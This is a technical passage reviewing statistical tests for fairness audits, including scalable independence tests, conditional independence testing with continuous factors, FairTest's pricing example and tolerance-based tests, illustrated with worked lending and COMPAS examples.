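*Multiscale Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Scanning for Conditional Dependency* (2026) is one of the few studies with simulated datasets of more than a million records, but it uses them to measure running time, with 30 repetitions per size. A correct 5% test would give one or two false alarms in 30 datasets, far too few to estimate the rate. The study does show that a test can run at this scale. Its own method takes time almost proportional to the sample size, while most competitors stopped working beyond a certain size.

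The lack of simulations hardly matters for a permutation test on exchangeable records, because the proof of its false alarm rate covers every n. Closed-form approximations usually improve as n grows, but not for sparse tables and perhaps not for small groups. An auditor can check the approximation by shuffling the labels of the real dataset 1,000 times, running the closed-form test on each shuffled copy and counting the rejections. Every copy has the same ties, outliers and group sizes as the real data. If the rejection rate is acceptable, the auditor can use the closed form for other tests on similar data.

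More records do not help if they are not exchangeable. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, simulated pairs of independent random walks, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. As the number of records rose from 50 to 5,000, the average distance correlation between the walks stayed near 0.50, while the average between their steps fell from 0.24 to 0.025. Zhu and Xie prove that the permutation test's false alarm rate for such walks tends to 100% as n grows, because the average of the shuffled distance covariances shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the observed distance covariance does not shrink.

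### Avoiding the full pairwise matrix

In their basic form, distance covariance and HSIC compare every record with every other. For a million records, this requires two matrices, one for the outputs and one for the attributes. Each has 10¹² entries and takes up about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per entry. Software can compute the entries in pieces without storing them, but it still has to go through about 500 billion pairs. At a billion pairs per second, one evaluation takes about 8 minutes, and a test with 999 shuffles takes almost six days.

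**Sorting** removes most of this cost for a single numerical score. If r(1), …, r(n) are the scores in increasing order, the sum of the distances between all pairs is

Σ (2i − n − 1) r(i)

For two groups, the auditor can calculate D₁, D₂ and D₁₂ from this sum for each group and for all records together. Similar algorithms exist for two numerical variables. The result is the same as before, so sorting changes neither the false alarm rate nor the power.

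Shen and colleagues tested a million pairs of values within 10 seconds using such an algorithm and their chi-squared critical value. Kontemeniotis and colleagues took 0.013 seconds to compute one coefficient on 50,000 records and 8.9 seconds to run a permutation test with 499 shuffles. If the time grows as n log n, the same test on a million records would take about four minutes on their laptop. One such test is therefore practical, but 200 tests of that size with 3,999 shuffles each would take about four days.

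**Random features** make HSIC feasible for text embeddings, where sorting does not work. The Nyström method describes each output by its similarity to a limited set of reference points, and random Fourier features describe it by cosines with random frequencies. HSIC then needs only the covariances between these features and the attribute. In the experiments of *Nyström M-Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2023), the earlier versions of both methods use √n features. For a million outputs, that is 1,000 features each, which take 8 gigabytes to store instead of 8 terabytes.

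With a few groups, each shuffle then takes roughly a billion additions. But if both variables need √n features, multiplying them takes √n × √n × n = n² steps, so the method saves memory but not time. Shuffling keeps the level exact as long as the choice of features does not depend on which output belongs to which person. Zhang, Filippi and colleagues also simulate the null distribution from the eigenvalues of the feature covariances, which is faster but only approximate. With either method, the test loses power against differences that the features don't capture.

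Another method, from Zhang and colleagues, splits the data into **blocks** of B records, computes HSIC in each block and averages the results. With a million records and B = 1,000, this takes a billion comparisons instead of a trillion. The average is approximately normally distributed, and shuffling once within each block is enough to estimate the average's variance.

The false alarm rate only approximately matches the chosen level, and it depends on the number of blocks. For yes-or-no decisions and two groups, the normal approximation gives a false alarm rate of about 6.7% with ten large blocks and 5.3% with 1,000. Larger blocks give more power but leave fewer blocks, which makes the approximation worse. The test can still have much less power than one using the full statistic. With 1,000 blocks of 1,000 records, the noise in the average is about 32 times that of the full statistic. HSIC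 grows roughly with the square of a small shift in scores, so the smallest detectable shift is between five and six times as large as with the full statistic.

**Subsampling** is simpler. A permutation test on a random subset keeps its level exactly, but with 10,000 records out of a million, the smallest detectable gap is about ten times as large. If a group has 1,000 members among a million records, a random subset of 11,000 contains only about 11 of them. The auditor can keep all 1,000 and draw 10,000 records from everyone else. The test is still valid because, under independence, the outputs have the same distribution in every group, and selecting people by group does not change that. The variance of the estimated difference in average scores is then only about 10% higher than with the full dataset.

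Some methods average the coefficient over many small subsamples, which causes further problems. Shen and colleagues applied one such method to blood measurements from 98 people, 10 of whom had pancreatic cancer. Most of the subsamples contained nobody with the disease, and the method found none of the 19 associations that the permutation test found.

**Faster shuffles** can keep the exact guarantee. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) proves that a permutation test is valid for every n if it draws reorderings from any subgroup that leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. A subgroup is a set of reorderings that also contains every combination and reversal of its members. For example, an auditor whose records are spread over many servers can shuffle the labels within each server, which avoids moving data between them. The test loses little power if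 the records were assigned to servers at random.

Cyclic shifts, which move all labels by the same number of places, also form a subgroup. A fast Fourier transform gives the correlation for all n shifts in about n log n steps. With a million records, the smallest possible p-value is one in a million. *Fast computation of p-values for the permutation test based on Pearson's correlation* (2018) uses the transform to speed up random shuffling, and includes a version whose p-values are provably conservative. This approach works for correlations, including rank correlations, but correlations can miss a difference in spread between groups.

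**Closed-form critical values** require no shuffling. The chi-squared test for distance correlation is conservative but loses little power for a single score. *High-Dimensional Independence Testing via Maximum and Average Distance Correlations* (2020) extends it to the largest of many distance correlations. If several of the variables carry the same information, the extended test's p-values are larger than those from shuffling, so it loses power. A gamma approximation for HSIC had almost the same power as shuffling in Shen and colleagues' simulations, but Zhang, Filippi and colleagues warn that its accuracy is not guaranteed even in large samples.

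In *Coverage correlation*, Yang, Azadkia and Wang (2026) propose a rank-based coefficient with an approximately normal null distribution. They place a square of area 1/n around each pair of ranks and measure the share of the unit square left uncovered. Under independence this share approaches 1/e, or about 37%, and dependence increases it. The calculation takes about n log n steps. The coefficient is designed for relationships that lie close to a curve, so it is a less natural choice for detecting a modest shift in one group's scores.

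Yang and colleagues give the strongest reason to want a closed-form test. Genetics researchers test so many pairs of genes that a single result may need a p-value of 10⁻⁸, which would take about 100 million shuffles. However, simulations at the 5% level cannot show whether an approximation is accurate that far into the tail. An auditor who needs very small p-values can run the closed-form test on everything and use permutation only to confirm its rejections. Rejecting independence only when both tests reject it keeps the false alarm rate at or below the permutation test's level, and most of the tests need no shuffling.

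## Testing dependence after controlling for legitimate factors

A system can fail the independence criterion for a reason the auditor accepts. If one group has higher incomes and a lender's system approves by income alone, the groups' approval rates differ. Auditors therefore often also test whether the output still depends on the attribute among people with the same qualifications, or the same true outcome. The tests described so far need only small changes when these factors take a few values, but when the factors are continuous, no test can control false alarms without further assumptions.

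### Conditional mutual information and equalised odds

Let Z stand for the legitimate factors. Conditional mutual information (conditional MI) is the MI between output and attribute among people with the same value of Z, averaged over the values:

I(R;A|Z) = Σ p(z) I(R;A|Z=z)

The conditional mutual information I(R;A|Z) equals H(R,Z) + H(A,Z) − H(R,A,Z) − H(Z). It is zero exactly when R and A are independent given Z.

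If Z is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repays, this condition is the separation criterion. For yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, it is the same as equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, prefer separation to demographic parity because a perfect predictor always satisfies it. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its accuracy was similar for black and white defendants, but its false positive rate was about 20% higher for black defendants and its false negative rate about 20% lower.

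*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* proves that a small conditional MI limits the dependence any auditor can find. If a function of the output R and a function of the attribute A both lie between −1 and 1 and average zero at every value of the true outcome Z, the absolute value of their covariance given Z is on average at most √(2 I(R;A|Z)). A conditional MI of 0.0002 nats therefore limits this average to 0.02.

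The result depends largely on which factors the auditor controls for. If the auditor accepts postcode as a legitimate factor and postcode nearly determines race, conditional MI is close to zero whatever the system does. The true outcome can also be a poor factor, because a lender only learns whether the people it approved repay. Xi and Yu assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate and fair, and leave that judgement to domain experts.

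### A few strata

A stratum is the set of records that share a value of Z. Suppose the lender's 1,000 applicants fall into two income classes:

| Income class | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 | Approval rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 120 of 300 | 40 of 100 | 40% and 40% |
| Lower | 30 of 200 | 60 of 400 | 15% and 15% |
| Total | 150 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 30% and 20% |

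The totals are those of the earlier example, with an MI of 0.0067 nats and a p-value of 0.00025. Within each income class the approval rates are equal, so the conditional MI is zero. The opposite can also happen:

| Income class | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 | Approval rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 45 of 100 | 105 of 300 | 45% and 35% |
| Lower | 80 of 400 | 20 of 200 | 20% and 10% |
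| Total | 125 of 500 | 125 of 500 | 25% and 25% |

Here the overall MI is zero, but group 1 has a ten-point advantage in both classes. Neither test can replace the other.

To test conditional independence, the auditor computes G in each stratum and adds the results. The sum is 2n times the plug-in conditional MI. If R and A are independent given Z, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K(r−1)(s−1) degrees of freedom, where K is the number of strata. In the second table, G is 3.15 for the higher class and 10.32 for the lower. The sum is 13.47, which with two degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.0012.

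The same method tests equalised odds, with one stratum for each true outcome. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) instead runs a separate test for each outcome at the 2.5% significance level, which keeps the overall level at 5% and shows which error rate differs. It found a violation in every model it tested. Its tests are one-sided, so they can detect only differences that disadvantage black defendants.

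The summed test loses power when there are many strata. If dependence as strong as in the second table were spread over 100 strata, the test would detect it only about 23% of the time. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test adds up the signed differences between observed and expected approvals before squaring, so for two groups it has one degree of freedom regardless of the number of strata. It would detect the same dependence about 95% of the time if every stratum favoured the same group, but it can miss dependence when some strata favour one group and some favour the other.

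Many strata also make the tables sparse. Five outputs, four groups and 1,000 strata give 20,000 cells, so 100,000 records average only five per cell. The auditor can replace the chi-squared critical value with one obtained by shuffling the attribute labels within each stratum. The permutation guarantee applies if the records within each stratum are exchangeable.

Shuffling the labels across the whole sample tests the wrong hypothesis, even if the statistic is conditional MI. In the first table, it would break the link between group and income, a link the null hypothesis allows. *Learning non-parametric Markov networks with mutual information* (Leppä-aho, Räisänen and colleagues, 2017) shuffles this way. *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (Runge, 2017) shows in a simulation with 1,000 records that estimates from the shuffled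 data were too low, which leads to extra false alarms.

Within-stratum shuffling stops working when nearly every record has its own combination of factors, because there is nothing to swap. A common remedy is to sort a continuous factor into bins, but Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* that independence at each exact value of Z does not imply independence within a bin. An auditor who put both income classes of the first table into one bin would again get a p-value of 0.00025, even though the system considers only income. If approval rates and group shares change smoothly with income, halving the bin width divides the leftover gap in approval rates between groups by about four. With a million records, however, even a small gap can be statistically significant.

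### Why continuous factors are harder

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this problem extends beyond binning. If a test keeps its false alarm rate within a given level for every distribution in which R and A are independent given a continuous Z, its power never exceeds that level, whatever the number of records or the true dependence. A 5% test of this kind therefore detects a dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random in one audit out of 20.

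The theorem still holds if the output and the attribute are categorical, as long as Z is continuous. It also holds if all the variables are bounded, and a larger sample does not get around it.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) explains the theorem with an example. Z is a random number, and R and A are each the digit in its thirtieth decimal place plus independent noise. At the paper's noise level, R and A have a correlation of 0.89, but they are independent given Z because Z contains the digit that links them. A test that doesn't examine that digit can't distinguish this case from one where the system uses the attribute directly, since in both cases R and A are strongly related and Z seems irrelevant. If the test detects the direct use, it also rejects independence in the hidden-digit case, which is a false alarm.

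The theorem allows for strong conditional dependence. Shah and Peters show that some dependent distributions are well separated from every distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis. The theorem also does not affect tests of unconditional independence, which can rely on shuffling.

An auditor therefore has to rule out some distributions in advance, for example by assuming that approval rates change smoothly with income. That assumption is usually reasonable for a lending system, but it is harder to defend when Z has hundreds of features, because the auditor then has few similar records to compare.

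### Tests based on regression

Shah and Peters propose a test that places the assumption on two regressions. The auditor predicts the output and the attribute separately from Z, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each record. The test statistic T, which they call the generalised covariance measure, is the average product divided by the standard deviation of the products, multiplied by √n. The auditor rejects conditional independence at the 5% level if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

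The test is valid in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors, measured against the true averages given Z, shrinks faster than 1/n. With a million records and two equally accurate regressions, the typical error in an estimated approval probability must be well below three percentage points.

The measure can miss dependence that averages out, such as when a system favours one group at low incomes and the other at high incomes. An MI test on the prediction errors might detect this dependence, but it can give false alarms even when both regressions are perfect. Shah and Peters give an example in which the spread of both errors depends on Z. Large errors then tend to occur together, so the errors are dependent even though R and A are independent given Z.

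The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) applies a measure similar to HSIC to what remains after regression on Z. It can detect more kinds of dependence, but He and colleagues show that it is sensitive to regression error. If the regressions stay the same while the number of test records, n, grows, the statistic approaches a positive value and the critical value shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the test eventually rejects almost every time. In two of their simulations, the false alarm rates at a nominal 5% were 21% and 10%. In another, with 200 test records, training the regressions on 1,000 records instead of 200 kept the rate under control. Fitting the regressions on separate data is not enough, because their errors can still be related.

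This makes KCI results on large datasets hard to interpret. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) used KCI to check models trained to satisfy equalised odds. Models with deterministic predictions failed almost every time, while those with randomised predictions often passed, but only if the test set was small enough relative to the training data. A rejection on a larger test set could come from a small remaining unfairness or from errors in the test's own regressions, and the p-value does not show which.

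*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) proposes a kernel test for data that arrive over time. It proves that sufficiently accurate regressions limit the excess false alarms over a fixed period, but notes that the known rates of improvement can be slow.

### The conditional randomisation test

If the auditor knows the distribution of the attribute given the factors, an exact test is possible. Candès and colleagues introduced the conditional randomisation test for this case. Berrett and colleagues describe its steps:

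1. Keep every record's output and factors, and draw a new attribute value from the distribution of A given that record's Z.
2. Compute the test statistic on the new dataset.
3. Repeat this M times and compute the add-one p-value, as in a permutation test.

Under the null hypothesis, the output gives no information about the attribute beyond what Z gives, so the real labels are statistically equivalent to another draw from the known distribution of the attribute given Z. The false alarm rate is then at most the chosen level for any sample size n and any statistic fixed in advance, including a conditional MI estimate. Shah and Peters's theorem does not apply, because it depends on cases that the known distribution rules out.

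An auditor who invents the applicants knows this distribution. Otherwise, the auditor has to estimate it, preferably from separate records that contain the attribute and the factors but need not contain outputs. Berrett and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is then at most

level + total variation distance

The distance is the largest difference between the true and estimated models in the probability of any event involving all n labels. It can be large even if the estimated model is nearly right for each person. Suppose everyone's true probability of belonging to group 1 is 51% and the estimate is 50%. The distance is 0.25 for 1,000 records and 0.68 for 10,000, so at a 5% level the bounds are 30% and 73%, respectively.

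For a large M, some statistic comes close to this bound, but only one that detects this particular error, such as the number of people in group 1. This error would hardly affect an MI estimate, because it is unrelated to the output. Errors matter most when they depend on the same factors as the output. If the model omitted income in the lender's first table, the test would wrongly reject. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) also describes the general bound as pessimistic and derives smaller ones. For one of its statistics, predicting the output accurately from the factors reduces the excess further.

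Berrett and colleagues estimate that an audit of n outputs needs far more than nk separate records if the model has the right form and k parameters. An audit of 10,000 outputs with a 20-parameter model would need far more than 200,000. Simple statistics seem to need fewer. In their simulations with 50 test records, 20 factors and a correlation as the statistic, the false alarm rate was close to 5% once the separate sample was larger than the test sample. When the model had the wrong form, the rate rose with the size of the error.

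They also propose a more robust version, the conditional permutation test, which reorders the existing labels instead of drawing new ones. It repeatedly picks pairs of records i and j and swaps their labels with odds of

q(a_j|z_i) q(a_i|z_j) / [ q(a_i|z_i) q(a_j|z_j) ]

where q is the probability of a label given the factors. In the lender's first table, 75% of the higher income class and a third of the lower class belong to group 1. For a higher-income person in group 1 and a lower-income person in group 2, the odds of a swap are 1 to 6. For two people in the same income class they are even.

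Assuming 50% instead of 51% for everyone has no effect on this version because the group totals never change. In the simulations where the model had the wrong form, this version often gave considerably fewer false alarms than the original test, but had slightly less power.

### Nearest-neighbour conditional MI

The KSG estimator extends to conditional MI. For each record, the auditor finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in output, attribute and factors together. The auditor then counts the records within that distance in the factors alone, n_Z, in output and factors, n_RZ, and in attribute and factors, n_AZ. Runge counts the record itself as well and uses

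I ≈ ψ(k) + (1/n) Σ [ ψ(n_Z(i)) − ψ(n_RZ(i)) − ψ(n_AZ(i)) ]

Popescu, Gerhardus and Runge (2023), in *Non-parametric Conditional Independence Testing for Mixed Continuous-Categorical Variables*, note that this kind of estimate has no known general null distribution. Runge therefore shuffles the labels locally, giving each record the label of one of its nearest neighbours in Z. In simulations with 1,000 records and one or eight continuous factors, choosing among 5 to 10 neighbours kept false alarm rates close to the nominal level. Using too many neighbours makes the shuffle more like an ordinary one and adds false alarms, while using too few reduces power. The guarantee is only approximate because neighbours' factors are similar, not identical.

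With one common estimator, small groups in a categorical attribute can also pull the estimate towards zero and hide a real dependence. The estimator sets the distance between any two groups to 1. If the other variables also run from 0 to 1, no two records are more than 1 apart. A record from a group with too few members then has every other record as a neighbour and contributes zero to the estimate. Popescu and colleagues avoid this by searching for neighbours only among records with the same categories.

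### The CONDOR study of opaque rankings

*Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) compares four conditional tests for an outside auditor. The auditor sees a ranking of people, their task-relevant features and their protected attributes, but cannot query the system. The paper's own method, CONDOR, uses kernel regression to remove what the features predict about the ranking and the attributes, then computes the distance correlation between the residuals. It obtains a p-value from a conditional randomisation test with an estimated attribute model. The other three tests are KCI, partial distance correlation and nearest-neighbour conditional MI, which used the same kind of randomisation as CONDOR.

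They first simulated 1,000 people and varied the direct influence of the attributes on the ranking from none to complete. They then took real features from COMPAS (6,172 people) and the Adult census data (48,842 people) and built rankings with a controlled amount of direct influence. As a control, they replaced the protected attribute with random noise, so no test should find any dependence.

| Test | Synthetic data without direct influence | Random-noise attribute | Real attributes, growing influence |
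|---|---|---|---|
| CONDOR | Did not reject | Did not reject | Rejected more |
| KCI | Rejected wrongly in two cases | Rejected wrongly | Rejected more |
| Partial distance correlation | Rejected wrongly in nearly every case | Rejected wrongly | Rejected more |
| Nearest-neighbour conditional MI | Similar to CONDOR | No wrong rejection described | Did not reject more |

The wrong rejections by partial distance correlation fit the high false alarm rates that Kontemeniotis and colleagues measured. But Ferrara and colleagues report individual p-values, not false alarm rates over many datasets, so their comparison cannot show how close any test's false alarm rate is to 5%.

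The noise control is also an easy test for CONDOR. Noise is unrelated to the features, so the attribute model is simple to estimate and the randomisation test is nearly exact. A harder control would be an artificial attribute that depends on the features but has no direct effect on the ranking.

In the synthetic data, a parameter γ controls how the features relate to the attributes. The paper's formula makes them independent at γ = 1, but its discussion of the results describes γ = 1 as the case where the features contain all the information about the attributes. The correct test result for a ranking with direct influence differs between the two cases, so the criticism of KCI at γ = 1 is hard to assess. The results without direct influence are not affected.

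Nearest-neighbour conditional MI performed worst on the real attributes. It was also the only method whose results showed ranking and attribute as independent overall but dependent given the features, a combination that Ferrara and colleagues call causally impossible. This combination can occur, as in the lender's second table, where group 2's higher incomes exactly offset its disadvantage within each class. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, call such cancellation a violation of faithfulness, an assumption that causal methods usually make. Exact cancellation is unlikely in these rankings, so an error in one of the two tests is more plausible.

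Ferrara and colleagues also audited five real datasets, using the recorded target as the ranking. They found a direct influence for only some attributes, including race in the Adult data. The target in Adult is a person's actual income category, which depends on many things the dataset does not record, so this result does not show that a ranking system discriminated.

CONDOR's and Runge's p-value formulas omit the added 1. With B = 1,000 random draws and an exact attribute model, this raises the false alarm rate only from 5% to 5.1%.

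The basic version's computing time grows with B n³, where B is the number of draws and n is the number of records. At a trillion operations per second, 1,000 draws on a million records would take about 30 years. For large datasets, Ferrara and colleagues suggest the Nyström method or random Fourier features, which would make the computation feasible but remove the features' influence less exactly.

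## Real-data audits where tiny dependence is statistically significant

With enough records, an auditor will reject independence for almost any real system, because two groups rarely have exactly equal rates. Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015), in *FairTest*, give a clear example. They simulated an online shop with a pricing scheme like one that the Wall Street Journal had found at the office retailer Staples. The shop gives a discount to customers within 20 miles of a competitor's store and charges everyone else the high price. The customers are nearly a million simulated people based on US census data. The FairTest tool then tested price against income on half of them:

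| | Income below $50,000 | Income of $50,000 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High price | 15,301 (6.1%) | 13,867 (5.7%) | 29,168 |
| Discount | 234,167 | 231,101 | 465,268 |
| Total | 249,468 | 244,968 | 494,436 |

FairTest's report gives a p-value of 3.34 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a normalised MI between 0.0001 and 0.0005.

### Checking the figures

The counts give a plug-in MI of 0.00005 nats. FairTest divides this by the smaller of the two entropies, here the entropy of the price (0.224). The normalised value is 0.00022, which is inside the reported interval.

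G is 49.8, which with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻¹². The reported p-value is 194 times as large because FairTest corrects for testing 224 subpopulations at once, multiplying the smallest p-value by 224, the next by 223 and so on. The two subpopulations in the same report fit this explanation. One has a smaller p-value than this and a multiplier of about 215, and the other has a larger p-value and a multiplier of about 169.

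The price depends on where people live, which is related to income, so exact independence is false and rejecting it is not a type I error. With this many records, the test would detect a gap of only 0.13 percentage points.

The result is still a poor reason to accuse the shop of discrimination. The gap is 0.47 percentage points, so about five more people in every 1,000 pay the high price in the lower-income group than in the higher-income group. Tramèr and colleagues describe the disparity in the whole population as nearly zero.

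### How FairTest ranks its findings

FairTest uses p-values only to filter its findings, then ranks the rest by strength of association. It first splits the data in half and builds a decision tree on one half, repeatedly dividing people by attributes such as state or race to find subpopulations with a strong association. It then tests those subpopulations on the other half, so that the search does not bias the tests.

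FairTest drops every subpopulation with a corrected p-value above 5% and ranks the others by the lower end of a confidence interval for the association. It also leaves out a subpopulation if a larger one containing it has an equally strong association. In the pricing example, 100 of the 224 subpopulations were significant and FairTest reported 21.

The two top-ranked groups were white people in California and black men in New York. In the California group, 7.8% of lower-income and 4.4% of higher-income customers paid the high price. In the New York group, the rates were 4.2% and 0.8%. Ranking by p-value would have put the 0.47-point gap in the whole population ahead of the 3.3-point gap in New York, because the New York group has only 2,198 people and therefore a larger p-value (8 × 10⁻⁵).

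A large gap can also have an acceptable explanation, which FairTest lets the auditor control for. In data on graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, the admission rate was 32% for women and 48% for men. After FairTest controlled for department, the remaining difference had a p-value of 0.80.

### Converting mutual information into a rate gap

Few people can judge whether 0.00005 nats is a lot, but an auditor can convert it into a difference in rates. Suppose two groups have shares q and 1 − q, the overall rate is p and the gap between the groups' rates is d. The first group's rate is then p + (1 − q)d and the second's is p − qd. MI is the weighted average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between each group's outputs and the overall outputs. For a small deviation e from the overall rate, this divergence is about e²/(2p(1 − p)), so

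I ≈ [ q(1 − q)²d² + (1 − q)q²d² ] / ( 2p(1 − p) ) = d² q(1 − q) / ( 2p(1 − p) )

Solving for the gap gives

d ≈ √( 2p(1 − p) I / ( q(1 − q) ) )

For the shop, q is 0.505, p is 0.059 and I is 0.00005, which reproduces the gap of 0.47 points. Suppose a lender has the same MI and approves half of all applicants, and one group makes up 1% of applicants. The gap is then √(2 × 0.25 × 0.00005 / 0.0099), or 5.0 points. An MI that is negligible for two equal groups can therefore correspond to a serious disadvantage for a small minority.

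The conversion needs a yes-or-no output. For a score or a text, the auditor may not know what decision someone will base on it. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, prove that MI limits the gap for every such decision, including any cut-off on a score. Their proof uses a sharpened form of Pinsker's inequality, which states that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions is at least V²/2, where V is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Applying the basic inequality to each group gives

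d ≤ √( 2I / ( q(1 − q) ) )

Gupta and colleagues use the fact that d cannot exceed V. In fact d cannot exceed V/2, because the probabilities that are higher in one group must balance those that are lower. The limit is therefore half as large:

d ≤ √( I / ( 2q(1 − q) ) )

For the shop, the bound is 1.0 point, about twice the actual gap. It is close to exact when the overall rate is 50% and loose when one outcome is rare.

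Gupta and colleagues also give a bound for several groups, but it loosens as the smallest group's share shrinks and quickly becomes useless. With a group of 1% and an MI of 0.00005 nats, it allows a gap of 50 points even after the same halving. Comparing each group with everyone else works better. Merging the other groups cannot increase the MI, so the two-group bound applies and limits the gap between the 1% group and everyone else to 5.0 points. All these bounds are for the true MI, so the auditor should use an upper confidence limit instead of the estimate.

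### Testing against a tolerance

A tolerance test checks whether the dependence exceeds an acceptable amount, rather than whether there is any. Its null hypothesis is that the gap, or the mutual information, is at most a tolerance fixed in advance.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes the version for gaps. The auditor subtracts the tolerance from the observed gap and divides by the gap's standard error. The result is approximately normal, so a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects if it exceeds 1.645. For the lender with approval rates of 30% and 20% on 1,000 records, the standard error is 2.7 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the statistic is 1.84 and the p-value is 0.033. With a tolerance of 6 points, the test no longer rejects. For the shop, it rejects only if the tolerance is below 0.36 points.

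Tolerance tests need more data than tests of independence, because only the part of the gap above the tolerance counts as evidence. For 80% power, Singh and colleagues' formula for the number of records is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [ σ₁²/s + σ₂²/(1 − s) ] / (true gap − tolerance)²

where s is the share of records from group 1 and σ² is a group's rate times one minus that rate. If the true rates are 30% and 20% and the groups are equal, the auditor needs about 580 records with a tolerance of zero and about 2,300 with a tolerance of 5 points. The formula is slightly cautious, since it uses the two-sided value of 1.96 for a one-sided test.

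For MI, the auditor needs the distribution of the plug-in estimate when the true MI is above zero. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, prove a general result for smooth functions of the shares in a table. Applied to MI, it shows that √n (Î − I), where Î is the estimate, approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance

σ² = Σ p(r,a) ( ln [ p(r,a) / ( p(r) p(a) ) ] )² − I²

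The standard error is σ/√n, where σ² is the variance of the logarithms in the MI formula. For the shop, the standard error is 0.000014 nats, and the 95% interval for the normalised MI runs from 0.00010 to 0.00035. FairTest's interval is wider because it allows for many subpopulations.

Under independence, σ is zero, so the normal limit fails and the chi-squared limit applies instead. The normal approximation is also unreliable when dependence is weak, because σ² is then about 2I and the standard error changes quickly with I, the MI being estimated. For the lender's 1,000 records, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0138 nats, which includes zero even though the test of independence has a p-value of 0.00025.

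When dependence is weak, a noncentral chi-squared distribution approximates the distribution of G better. This is the distribution of a sum of squared normal variables whose means are not all zero. It has the usual (r−1)(s−1) degrees of freedom and a noncentrality (the sum of the squared means) of 2nI. The null hypothesis now includes every MI from zero up to the tolerance. The false alarm rate is highest when the true MI equals the tolerance, so the auditor calculates the critical value for that MI.

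For the lender, a 5-point gap corresponds to an MI of 0.00167 nats, which gives a noncentrality of 3.3. The 5% critical value for G is therefore 12.0, compared with 3.84 for the test of independence. The observed G of 13.4 has a p-value of 0.033, the same as in the test on the gap. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.083, so it does not reject at the 5% level. Shuffling the labels does not help here because it shows how the estimate varies when the MI is zero, not when it equals the tolerance.

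### Certifying violations and screening for them

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes two purposes of a tolerance test. An auditor who formally declares a violation wants few false alarms, while one looking for early warnings may accept more of them to miss fewer violations. The paper defines disparity as the difference between a group's average on some measure and a reference value, and specifies in advance which direction of difference is harmful.

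The proposed method for formal declarations is constrained empirical likelihood (CEL). It gives the records unequal weights, chosen to make the data as probable as possible while the weighted disparity equals a candidate value. The test statistic compares the best fit within the tolerance with the best fit at any disparity of zero or more. If the true disparity equals the tolerance, the statistic's limiting distribution is half at zero and half chi-squared with one degree of freedom. The 5% critical value is therefore 2.71, which a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 10% of the time.

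Tang and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate tends to 5% when the disparity equals the tolerance, and to zero for any smaller fixed disparity. In large samples, the test is nearly the same as the one-sided test on the gap, since its cutoff of 2.71 is the square of the one-sided test's cutoff of 1.645. Its advantage is in small samples with skewed data.

For early warnings, they propose two tests called SEL and ASEL, which allow more false alarms at the tolerance. With their settings, the theoretical rate for ASEL is 12.6%. They also measured all the tests in simulations with 1,000 people in 26 groups, where every group had the same disparity and the tolerance was 0.25 standard deviations. The table shows how often each test flagged at least one group, after a correction for the number of groups that aims at 5%:

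| True disparity in every group | CEL | SEL | ASEL | One-sided t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 23% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 1% | 28% | 56% | 1% |
| 0.25 (equal to the tolerance) | 5% | 27% | 90% | 3% |

Each rate comes from only 100 simulated audits, so CEL's true rate could easily be 2% or 9% instead of the observed 5%. The failures of SEL and ASEL are far too large to be due to chance. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these two tests do not control false alarms across groups.

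Both screening tests also include a component that compares two random halves of the same group. This is a basic flaw, because the expected difference between the halves is zero whatever the group's disparity. An alarm from this component alone contains no information about unfairness, yet in large samples both tests raise such alarms in 5% of audits of a perfectly fair system. An auditor who can accept a 12.6% false alarm rate at the tolerance would do better to run CEL at that level, because the large-sample formulas then give CEL a power of 80%, compared with 74% for ASEL, when the disparity is two standard errors above the tolerance.

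Tang and colleagues then audited the COMPAS risk scores. Among defendants with a score of 5 or higher, a larger share of black defendants than white defendants reoffended, so a high score was wrong more often for white defendants. CEL gave a 90% lower bound of 2.51 percentage points for the difference. They conclude that the difference exceeds a tolerance of 1 point, at both the 90% and the 95% level, but do not conclude that it exceeds 3 points.

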